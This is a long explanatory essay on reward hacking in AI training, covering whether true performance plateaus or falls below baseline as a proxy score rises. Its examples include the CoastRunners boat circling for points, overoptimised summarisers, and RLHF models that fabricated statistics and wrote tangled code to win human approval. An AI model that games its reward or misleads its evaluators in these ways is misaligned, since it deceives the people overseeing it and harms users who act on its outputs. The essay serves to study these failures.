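# When an AI system's score rises and its real performance does not: telling a plateau from a fall below baseline in reward hacking

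## Two ways a score can mislead, and why the baseline decides between them

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on a measure by exploiting the measure's flaws. Developers can rarely measure directly what they want from a system, so they optimise it for something they can count, such as points in a game, passed tests or a rater's approval. This substitute usually tracks the real goal well enough at first, but under heavy optimisation a higher score may no longer mean better performance. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation among the field's many overlapping names for the problem.

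Once the score stops tracking the goal, real performance may level off while the score keeps rising, or it may fall below its level before optimisation began. The working labels here are "decoupling" for the plateau and "reversal" for the drop; neither is an established term.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Despite this,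 it averaged 20 percent more points than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for hitting targets had changed the best strategy from finishing the race to circling.

The agent performed worse than people, who mostly try to finish the game when they play it. Whether it also performed worse than it did before training is unknown, because OpenAI published no finishing rate for the untrained agent. An agent that presses the controls at random probably finishes few races or none. If so, training did not change how many races the agent finished.

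In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a simplified copy of the game, a small square track on which an agent gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile moving clockwise and loses 1 point per step. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earns as much as driving laps. A second score, hidden from the agent, records net clockwise movement. Both learning algorithms they trained ended up stepping back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) notes that this behaviour leaves the hidden score on the same track at zero.

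Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models on a text version of the track. After reinforcement learning, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without any training on the task, earning a visible reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The visible reward barely separates the two behaviours. How badly the trained models did depends on what they are compared with. They had started near the floor on both scores, so training did not make them worse by the hidden score, but they scored almost 50 points lower on it than the model that drives laps.

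### The terms

The proxy is the measurable score that developers optimise a system for in place of what they want, such as the points in CoastRunners. The true score is the best available independent measure of what they want, such as races finished or net clockwise movement. The baseline is the true score of a named comparison system, normally the same system before the optimisation in question. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that a system uses to choose its outputs or actions.

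For chatbots, the proxy is often itself a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how much it predicts people would like it. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its answers, scoring them with the reward model and reinforcing those that score well. The reward model's score is a proxy for the goal, which is what people actually prefer.

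Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise and needs no further training. The system generates n answers to a question and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The more answers it generates, the more likely it is to return one whose proxy score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this weakness to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

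Optimisation pressure is how hard someone has pushed the proxy. Researchers measure it in training steps, in the number of samples n, or in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. KL divergence is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is than under the starting model. A value of zero means the distribution has not changed. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 for 4 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so many more samples move the distribution only a little further.

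KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. They also note that some changes to a model increase the divergence without changing either score.

### Four verdicts

The scores below are invented. The proxy rises identically in four runs, and only the true score differs.

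| Stage | Proxy, all runs | True score, run A | True score, run B | True score, run C | True score, run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | no measurement |
| Early | 45 | 58 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Middle | 70 | 58 | 59 | 51 | 58 |
| Late | 90 | 58 | 55 | 38 | 54 |
| Verdict at the late stage | | decoupling | past-peak decline | reversal | undetermined |

In run A, the true score gains 8 points and then stays level while the proxy doubles. This is decoupling, in which the proxy keeps rising while the true score stays flat, at or above the baseline. A true score that stayed at 50 throughout would also count. Run B shows past-peak decline, because the true score has lost 7 of the 12 points it gained but the system is still better than it was at the start. Run C is a reversal, because its true score ends 12 points below its starting value.

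Run D is undetermined because nobody measured the starting system. Its true score fell from 62 to 54, which is a past-peak decline if the starting value was 50 and a reversal if it was 56. Imprecise measurement has the same effect as a missing baseline. If each comparison had a margin of error of 6 points, run B's 5-point lead over its start could be noise, and run B would be undetermined too.

A verdict also applies only to the stage at which the run was measured. At the middle stage, run C was at 51, one point above its baseline, so anyone who stopped measuring there would have classified it as past-peak decline.

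### Three definitions applied to the same curves

Researchers disagree about which of these patterns count as reward hacking. Much of the disagreement arises because they compare the optimised system with different baselines.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare pairs of policies. Write J₁ for a policy's expected proxy score and J₂ for its expected true score. The two measures are "hackable" over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

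J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

That is, switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy and lower the true score. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true score, while cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0 and 2, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy and lower the true score.

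Gao and colleagues look for a decline after a peak. They use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising so far against an imperfect model that performance on the true objective eventually falls. Khalaf and colleagues formalise the same idea as a "hacking threshold", the level of optimisation pressure beyond which the true score falls while the proxy and the KL divergence keep rising.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by two conditions. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under some base policy. Without this condition, optimising the exact opposite of the true reward would count as hacking, when it is simply a bad choice of target. Second, the policy optimised for the proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy does.

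Here are the three tests applied to runs A, B and C and to two further invented runs. The proxy rises throughout, and the base policy is the system before optimisation. The pairs test covers only the four stages of each run.

| Run | True score over four stages | Some pair with proxy up, true score down | Decline after a peak | Ends below the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 58, 58, 58 | no | no | no |
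| B | 50, 62, 59, 55 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 50, 62, 51, 38 | yes | yes | yes |
| E | 50, 44, 55, 60 | yes | no | no |
| F | 50, 45, 40, 35 | yes | no earlier rise | yes |

Run B is the contested case because it is overoptimised according to Gao and colleagues but not reward hacking according to Laidlaw and colleagues. Run A passes every test in the table, so decoupling is not reward hacking under the base-policy definition. The shapes of runs E and F come from Khalaf and colleagues. They show that for best-of-n and similar methods, under stated assumptions, the true score can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They use the name reward hacking only for a rise followed by a fall, which excludes run F even though it does more damage than run B.

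The pairs test offers the strongest assurance, because if a proxy passes, no increase in it can lower the true score, whatever route the optimisation takes. Skalse and colleagues want this assurance because reinforcement learning is unpredictable and can jump suddenly to new behaviour. But almost no proxy passes. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose partly at random, a proxy passes only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true score does or if one of the two measures is constant. The proxy in run A would almost certainly fail on that wider set too. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It covers anything that could happen under a proxy, so it can't establish what happened in a particular case study.

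Looking for a peak is the most useful test for someone deciding when to stop, because it needs no outside comparison and gives warning while the system is still ahead of its starting point. For the same reason, it is a weak test of harm: run B fails it and is still worth having. It can also miss an exploit that was there from the beginning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives this as one reason to treat a rising proxy with a falling true score as a warning signal and not as an exhaustive definition. The other reason is that an exploit can raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work.

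The base policy is a practical threshold because, if optimisation leaves the true score below the base policy's, the designer might as well have used the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that merely mediocre results should not count as hacking, and a threshold excludes them. But the threshold depends on which base policy is chosen. If run B, which ends with a true score of 55, is compared with a previous release that scored 57, it becomes a case of reward hacking without any change in its own scores. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a system can fall below a good reference policy without doing harm, and that a single reference point cannot distinguish a slight shortfall from a disastrous one.

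These tests are more alike than they look. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of Skalse and colleagues to just two policies, the optimised one and a reference. The pairs test then becomes nearly the same comparison that Laidlaw and colleagues make. The remaining disagreement is about which policies to compare.

Leaving out the comparison with a baseline does not help. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as any case where the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward. In Wahi's counterexample, the proxy is the true score plus a large constant. It overestimates everything, yet it ranks all outputs correctly, and optimising it does no damage.

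People now use "reward hacking" loosely enough to include decoupling. Wang and colleagues write of "degrading or bypassing the intended objective", and the lagoon boat bypassed its objective whether or not it degraded anything. Their formal account, a few pages later, mentions only degrading. The broad sense is more useful for sorting cases. In that sense, reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the proxy's flaws, and the four verdicts separately describe what happened to the true score.

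### Which baseline, and which instrument

Four baselines are in common use or easy to defend, and each answers a different question.

- The same system before optimisation isolates what the optimisation did. It sets a low bar when the starting system is useless, as it was on the gridworld track.
- The previous release is what users would otherwise have had. Developers may have optimised that release for the same proxy, so a slow slide over many releases can look like a series of small and tolerable steps.
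- Human practice matters when the system takes over a job from people. Laidlaw and colleagues use a standard model of human driving as the base policy for their traffic simulation. A system can fall short of people because it is weak at the task, with no exploit involved.
- No system at all is the baseline that Marklund and colleagues favour, because it separates benefit from harm. It can be hard to estimate. Leike and colleagues add, in a discussion of side effects, that doing nothing is a problematic reference point when its own outcome is bad.

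Some studies use an agent that acts at random to represent having no system. Marklund and colleagues reject this because random actions change almost nothing in some environments and could do great damage in others. They measure how bad an outcome is by how far performance has dropped from the no-system value towards a second reference point, the value of a world whose course has no relation to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase has fallen only slightly below the no-system baseline.

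The true score needs as much care as the baseline, because it is also a measurement. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. Laidlaw and colleagues did much the same in their language-model experiment, and found that with enough optimisation pressure a policy could hack that reward model too. Wahi advises stating what the independent evaluation measures and not treating it as an oracle.

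A verdict on any case therefore requires first naming the baseline and the measure of real performance. For CoastRunners, the measure is OpenAI's own description of whether the boat finished, which includes no tally of races. The case is a reversal if the baseline is human players, but undetermined if the baseline is the agent before training.

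## Chat answers and summaries optimised against a learned reward model

Experiments with reward models can easily avoid the gap in the CoastRunners data, since the starting language model can answer the same prompts as every later version. The true score is expensive to measure because estimating how often people prefer one model's answers to another's takes many human judgements, and tracing a whole curve requires a new estimate at every point.

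### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Their experiment had five steps.

1. They took language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and trained them on human-written demonstrations of how to follow instructions. The main starting policy had 1.2 billion parameters.
2. They chose an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model. Its score counts as the true score by stipulation.
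3. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores decided which answer in each pair was better. This produced 100,000 labelled comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for testing.
4. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
5. They optimised the policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The longest best-of-n run went up to 60,000 answers per prompt.

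Afterwards they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. An average gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average, and a negative average is a reversal.

The proxy scores kept climbing while the gold scores rose, peaked and then declined. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a set of teaching slides, describes the best-of-n curves as flattening and then falling. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and a milder decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation, but its gold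 score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

This is at least past-peak decline. Gao and colleagues discuss where the gold score peaks and how it declines, but they do not say whether any run's average ended below zero. Their formulas show how far a run would have to go for that to happen.

The averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers, with a gold score of 0.48. It picked a sentence about tornadoes out of 100 answers (−0.34) and a definition of a pothole out of 30,000 (0.55). The heaviest optimisation produced the best gold score on this prompt, but only because the gold model rated a wrong answer above the right one.

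The gold model's mistakes matter more if the proxy makes the same ones. Exploiting a shared flaw raises both scores, so the exploit looks like a real improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with each other, so the results may not carry over to human judges.

### From the peak back to the baseline

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and R for the average gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for each method:

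best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both are positive in a run that peaks and declines, and their values depend on the method and the proxy. The logarithm is natural.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β). R returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the peak's distance. Since KL divergence is the square of d, the system is back at its baseline at 4 times the peak's KL.

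For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β. Because these logarithms differ by 1, the distance at the return to zero is e (about 2.72) times the distance at the peak, and the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times as large.

Neither ratio depends on α or β, so one table covers every proxy.

| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain left, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain left, reinforcement learning |
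|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 3 | 46% | 78% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 6 | −110% | 26% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

In practice, reinforcement learning is more dangerous than best-of-n, although best-of-n looks worse in the table. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows slowly with n, so a gold score that peaks at 100 answers per question returns to baseline only at about 5 million, and few developers would pay for that many. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty (a deduction from the reward for moving away from the starting model), Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The distance d therefore grows in proportion to the steps, and a run that peaks at step 1,000 would return to baseline by about step 2,700.

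All this assumes that the fits hold that far out. The best-of-n formula has passed one real test: Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. That took KL from about 6 to about 10, well short of a fourfold increase. A best-of-n run would cross zero inside the tested range only if its gold score peaked at a KL of 2.5 or less, which corresponds to about 32 answers or fewer. If the score peaked later, the crossing is an extrapolation. The reinforcement-learning formula is wrong near the start, where its slope is infinite.

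Both formulas also rule out a plateau, because with a positive β the gold score must fall without limit as d grows. A good fit around the peak is therefore weak evidence about whether the true score would eventually level off. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, since independent noise in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it.

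Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy k times during optimisation. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up across rounds, the gold score becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). The extra term moves both the peak and the return to baseline k times further out in d, or k² times in KL. Four rounds would therefore allow 16 times the KL before the gold score peaked. They expect the relation to break down when the rounds become too short.

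### Summaries that people judged

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The starting policy learned from summaries that the posters had written. The researchers then trained it against a reward model in the usual way, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They varied the strength of the penalty to produce a series of policies at increasing distances from the starting policy, up to a KL of 250. Paid labellers compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

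In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers' preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences". The policies used for the main results were optimised much less, to KL divergences of 14 and 18. The paper reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones.

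The anti-correlation between predicted and actual preferences does not show whether the most heavily optimised policy ended up worse than the one it started from. It would also appear if actual preferences fell from a peak but stayed above the baseline. Stiennon and colleagues' discussion gives no win rate for the policy at a KL of 250 or for its starting model. But a supervised model ten times the size of the starting model beat the human-written summaries 43 percent of the time, and the starting model presumably did no better. If so, the optimised policy was worse than its starting model only if its own win rate was below 43 percent.

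The samples suggest that the policy did fall that low. One overoptimised summary that OpenAI published begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Stiennon and colleagues describe such summaries as long and low in quality, though they still convey the rough gist of the post. Labellers seem very unlikely to have chosen them over a human-written summary four times in ten. Quality certainly declined after its peak, and it probably fell below the baseline.

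When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the correct version higher 97 percent of the time. But the reward model gave more weight to length than people did. The 1.3-billion-parameter version also scored a summary higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. A reward model with flaws like these can still have high average accuracy, but a policy strongly optimised against it will learn to exploit them.

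Quality peaks earlier when the proxy is worse. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched labellers' judgements about 57 percent of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50 percent, which is chance level, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

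Two human labellers agreed about 71 percent of the time on summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but only about 60 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6 points, on summaries from the optimised model of the same size. If judges find it harder to rank good summaries than mediocre ones, the measured true score may level off partly because it has become less sensitive to differences in quality, and that would look like decoupling.

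### A ceiling set by the preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a rule in which the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence.

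The reasoning starts from a simplified world. The gold scores of all possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of the answers suit any given prompt. The starting policy chooses among the suitable ones without knowing their scores, so it earns the average. Two separate limits then apply to any policy that tries to do better:

- Moving a KL divergence of K away from the starting policy can raise the average gold score by at most σ√(2K).
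- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those earns only the average. Even a policy that knew the exact gold score of every compared answer could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM, and the expected gain from that is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The lower limit is the one that binds, which gives

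gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Suppose p is 1 percent (an invented figure) and M is 300,000. The ceiling is then about 4.2 standard deviations, and increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 does not raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the ceiling, so a tighter proof could lower it by at most that factor.

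The ceiling limits how high the true score can go, but it does not show that the score will plateau rather than fall. In the construction that approaches the ceiling, the proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the data. A policy's expected gold score therefore equals its expected proxy score. The two rise and level off together, so neither decoupling nor reversal can occur. Actual reward models give some answers higher scores than the data support. A decline has to come from that miscalibration, which the theory leaves out. Letting K grow in line with log(pM) is a sensible limit, but the theorem does not show what happens to the true score if a developer exceeds it.

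The experiments repeat the gold-model design with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on different numbers of comparisons (M), from 600 to 300,000, and tested them by best-of-n, with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxies, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. The difference between √log M and log M was statistically significant only for the larger proxies.

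Because the law concerns peaks, it cannot distinguish a plateau from a fall. Taking the maximum over n keeps the best point on each curve and discards everything after it, and Aouad and colleagues do not say in their discussion whether the gold scores then flattened or declined. In summarising the field, they write that performance "can plateau or degrade". Similarly, according to the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), true quality "plateaus or even deteriorates". That paper studies methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and Aouad and colleagues report that it found a rise followed by a fall there too. They have yet to test their own law with human preferences or with a policy that they train. They only approximated reinforcement learning, by reweighting answers that the starting model had already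 produced.

### Several reward models instead of one

The clearest evidence that the same set-up can produce either a decline or no decline comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Coste and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Using clean labels and best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, they had difficulty observing any overoptimisation. It became easier to see when they deliberately mislabelled 25 percent of the comparisons, about as often as human annotators disagree.

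Overoptimisation also varied with the random seed. Among five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds, the one with the highest error on held-out comparisons showed no overoptimisation under best-of-n, while others with lower error did. A standard accuracy check would therefore have favoured models that showed overoptimisation over one that did not.

The remedy is to optimise against all five at once. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores:

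- the average of the five;
- the lowest of the five, which protects against an exploit as long as one model does not fall for it;
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance between the five, which discourages answers they disagree about.

Under best-of-n, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimisation, with or without mislabelled data. Taking the plain average still led to overoptimisation on the mislabelled data, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can pull the average up. Compared with optimising a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean data and 75 percent with mislabelled data.

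Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A KL penalty on its own needed a weight of 0.2 to remove overoptimisation, and this lowered performance considerably. This fits with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works much like stopping the run early. When Coste and colleagues used the ensemble with the small penalty and extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the gold score stayed close to its best.

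The method depends on disagreement between the models. On noisy data, the variance between the five grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their average, but by only about 20 percent under the variance penalty. If all five overrate the same thing, the variance stays small and the penalty does nothing. These five had the same training data and pretrained starting point, so shared errors are likely. Aouad and colleagues cite another study, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

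The answers to one of Coste and colleagues' sample prompts, which asks for the airport closest to Seattle, show an error that a preference model can easily miss. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. After reinforcement learning against a single reward model, the policy named the right airport and put it 10 miles away, but repeated over and over that it is a major hub. The answers from the two cautious ensembles read much better but gave less accurate distances, with one putting the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city.

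## Human approval that rose without more correct answers

Stiennon and colleagues treated human preference as the true score for summaries, because a summary has no answer key. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose tasks that have one, so they could check the human evaluators' judgments as well as the model's outputs. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of the model's outputs but the share of correct outputs hardly changed, which appears to be decoupling.

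### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities:

- Correctness, the true score, is the share of outputs that match an answer key or pass a full set of tests.
- Human approval is the share of outputs that people judge correct within a time limit.
- The training reward is an automatic score that imitates human judgement.

Only the training reward is strictly a proxy, because training did not use the evaluators' verdicts. If their approval also rises, the model has learned something that influences human evaluators as well as the automatic score.

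The first task uses QUALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picks an option and argues for it. Three to five readers with no time limit supplied the answer key. Wen and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned it on examples of such arguments, and then trained it against two reward models in separate runs. One was task-specific and was trained to imitate human judgements of answers and arguments. The other was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies.

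The second task uses APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counts as correct if it passes every unit test (an automatic check of its output for a given input), and a problem has 34 of these on average. The starting model was a fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each, so Wen and colleagues set the training reward to 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and only 0.49 between correctness and human verdicts.

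Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork judged the answers to questions, with three minutes per item. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per item, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged the two models on 250 items per task without knowing which model produced each output, and they earned more for accurate verdicts.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
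|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The second-to-last row covers only items that both models got wrong, so it compares them on the same items. Carelessness does not explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes on questions answered by either model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540).

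The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence. Asked about open-access journals, it and the starting model chose the same wrong option, but the trained model backed it with invented economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own few tests. One of its programs passed all of those tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

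### How flat correctness was

Wen and colleagues write that training "barely increases correctness" in all three set-ups. But their opening figure shows that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the general reward model, from about 52 percent to about 50.

A fall that small could easily be chance. If each model had answered 250 independently drawn items and got about half of them right, the 95 percent interval on the difference would be

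±1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 250) = ±8.8 points.

A measured change of −1.8 points would then be compatible with anything from a fall of almost 11 points to a gain of 7. Testing both models on the same items usually narrows this interval. How much it narrows depends on how often both models get the same item right or both get it wrong.

Wen and colleagues drew 200 of their 250 items from those on which the two models were both right or both wrong, which suits a comparison of how people react. They drew the other 50 from items that only one model got right, then reweighted the sample to represent the full set. Only those 50 items can show which model is correct more often. If D is the share of all items that exactly one model gets right, and q is the trained model's share of those, the change in correctness is D(2q − 1). With 50 items and q near one half, the 95% interval on 2q − 1 is about ±0.28,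 so the interval on the change is about ±0.28D even if D is known exactly. Hypothetically, that is ±3 percentage points if the models differ on 10 percent of items and ±11 points if they differ on 40 percent.

A finding of "no significant change" is therefore compatible with a plateau, but it may be just as compatible with a fall that users would notice. To call the result decoupling, one has to rule out such a fall, which takes a larger sample. A larger sample would have been cheap here, because both tasks have automatic answer keys and only the human verdicts cost money.

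Measured by correctness, a collapse is very unlikely but a modest fall below baseline remains plausible, so the results don't strictly settle whether performance fell or reached a plateau. The programming results are similarly uncertain. The starting model solved about 35 percent of the programming tasks, and 250 independent items could not rule out a 7-point drop, which would be a loss of a fifth of its correct programs.

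### A model that could only guess

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the code with the general reward model and found a more basic problem with the question task. They reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and slipping accuracy, but their trained models gave the same letter in about 98 percent of their answers. The published starting model already answered B 88.5 percent of the time.

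Chandna and colleagues traced this to the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could no longer be answered from the cut text. The reward model was given only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the story.

The starting model scored 52 percent on such questions, and that score had little room to change. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score 56 or 57 percent. Pure guessing would score 50, and the model could not have dropped far below that, since reliably choosing wrong answers requires knowing the right ones. The plateau may therefore have more to do with the missing text than with optimisation.

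Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts were therefore enough to prevent the fall, though the researchers did not test the two separately. This result doesn't support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking. They also did not repeat the human study.

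Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since people checking a model's work under time pressure have limited information too. This is a fair defence of using a reward model that never sees the story, but a weaker defence of hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, because no developer who wanted correct answers would do that.

The programs are better evidence because the experiment's code cut off the problem description in only about a third of cases, and a starting score of 35 percent could rise or fall. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, correctness rose on both tasks while approval rose only slightly or fell. The training method could therefore produce more correct programs, although with the two-test reward it produced more convincing ones. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, but they suspect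 that a tight limit on program length encouraged the dense code.

### Users who act on what they approve

A well-hidden mistake is worse than an obvious one for someone who has to decide whether to use an output, but a correctness score counts both equally. Suppose accepting a correct output is worth +1, accepting a wrong one is worth −1, and rejecting any output is worth 0. The value of 100 outputs is then the number of correct ones accepted minus the number of wrong ones accepted.

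The published figures are enough to estimate the value defined above, which equals correctness minus the evaluators' error rate. Correctness counts all correct outputs, whether people accept or reject them. The error rate counts wrong outputs accepted plus correct outputs rejected. Subtracting cancels the rejected correct outputs and leaves accepted correct outputs minus accepted wrong ones.

| Set-up | Correctness | Error rate | Value of 100 outputs |
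|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | about 52%, assumed level | 42.9% → 58.5% | +9 → −7 |
| Questions, general reward | about 52% → 50% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +11 → +2 |
| Programs | about 35%, assumed level | 31.3% → 45.7% | +4 → −11 |

By this broader true score, all three set-ups are reversals. In two of them, people acting on their own verdicts would have done better to ignore the trained model. The score would have stayed level only if correctness had risen by as many points as the error rate. The evidence that error rates rose is also stronger than the evidence that correctness stayed flat. Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models and found p-values of 0.003 for both question set-ups and 0.049 for the programming set-up, which had only ten evaluators.

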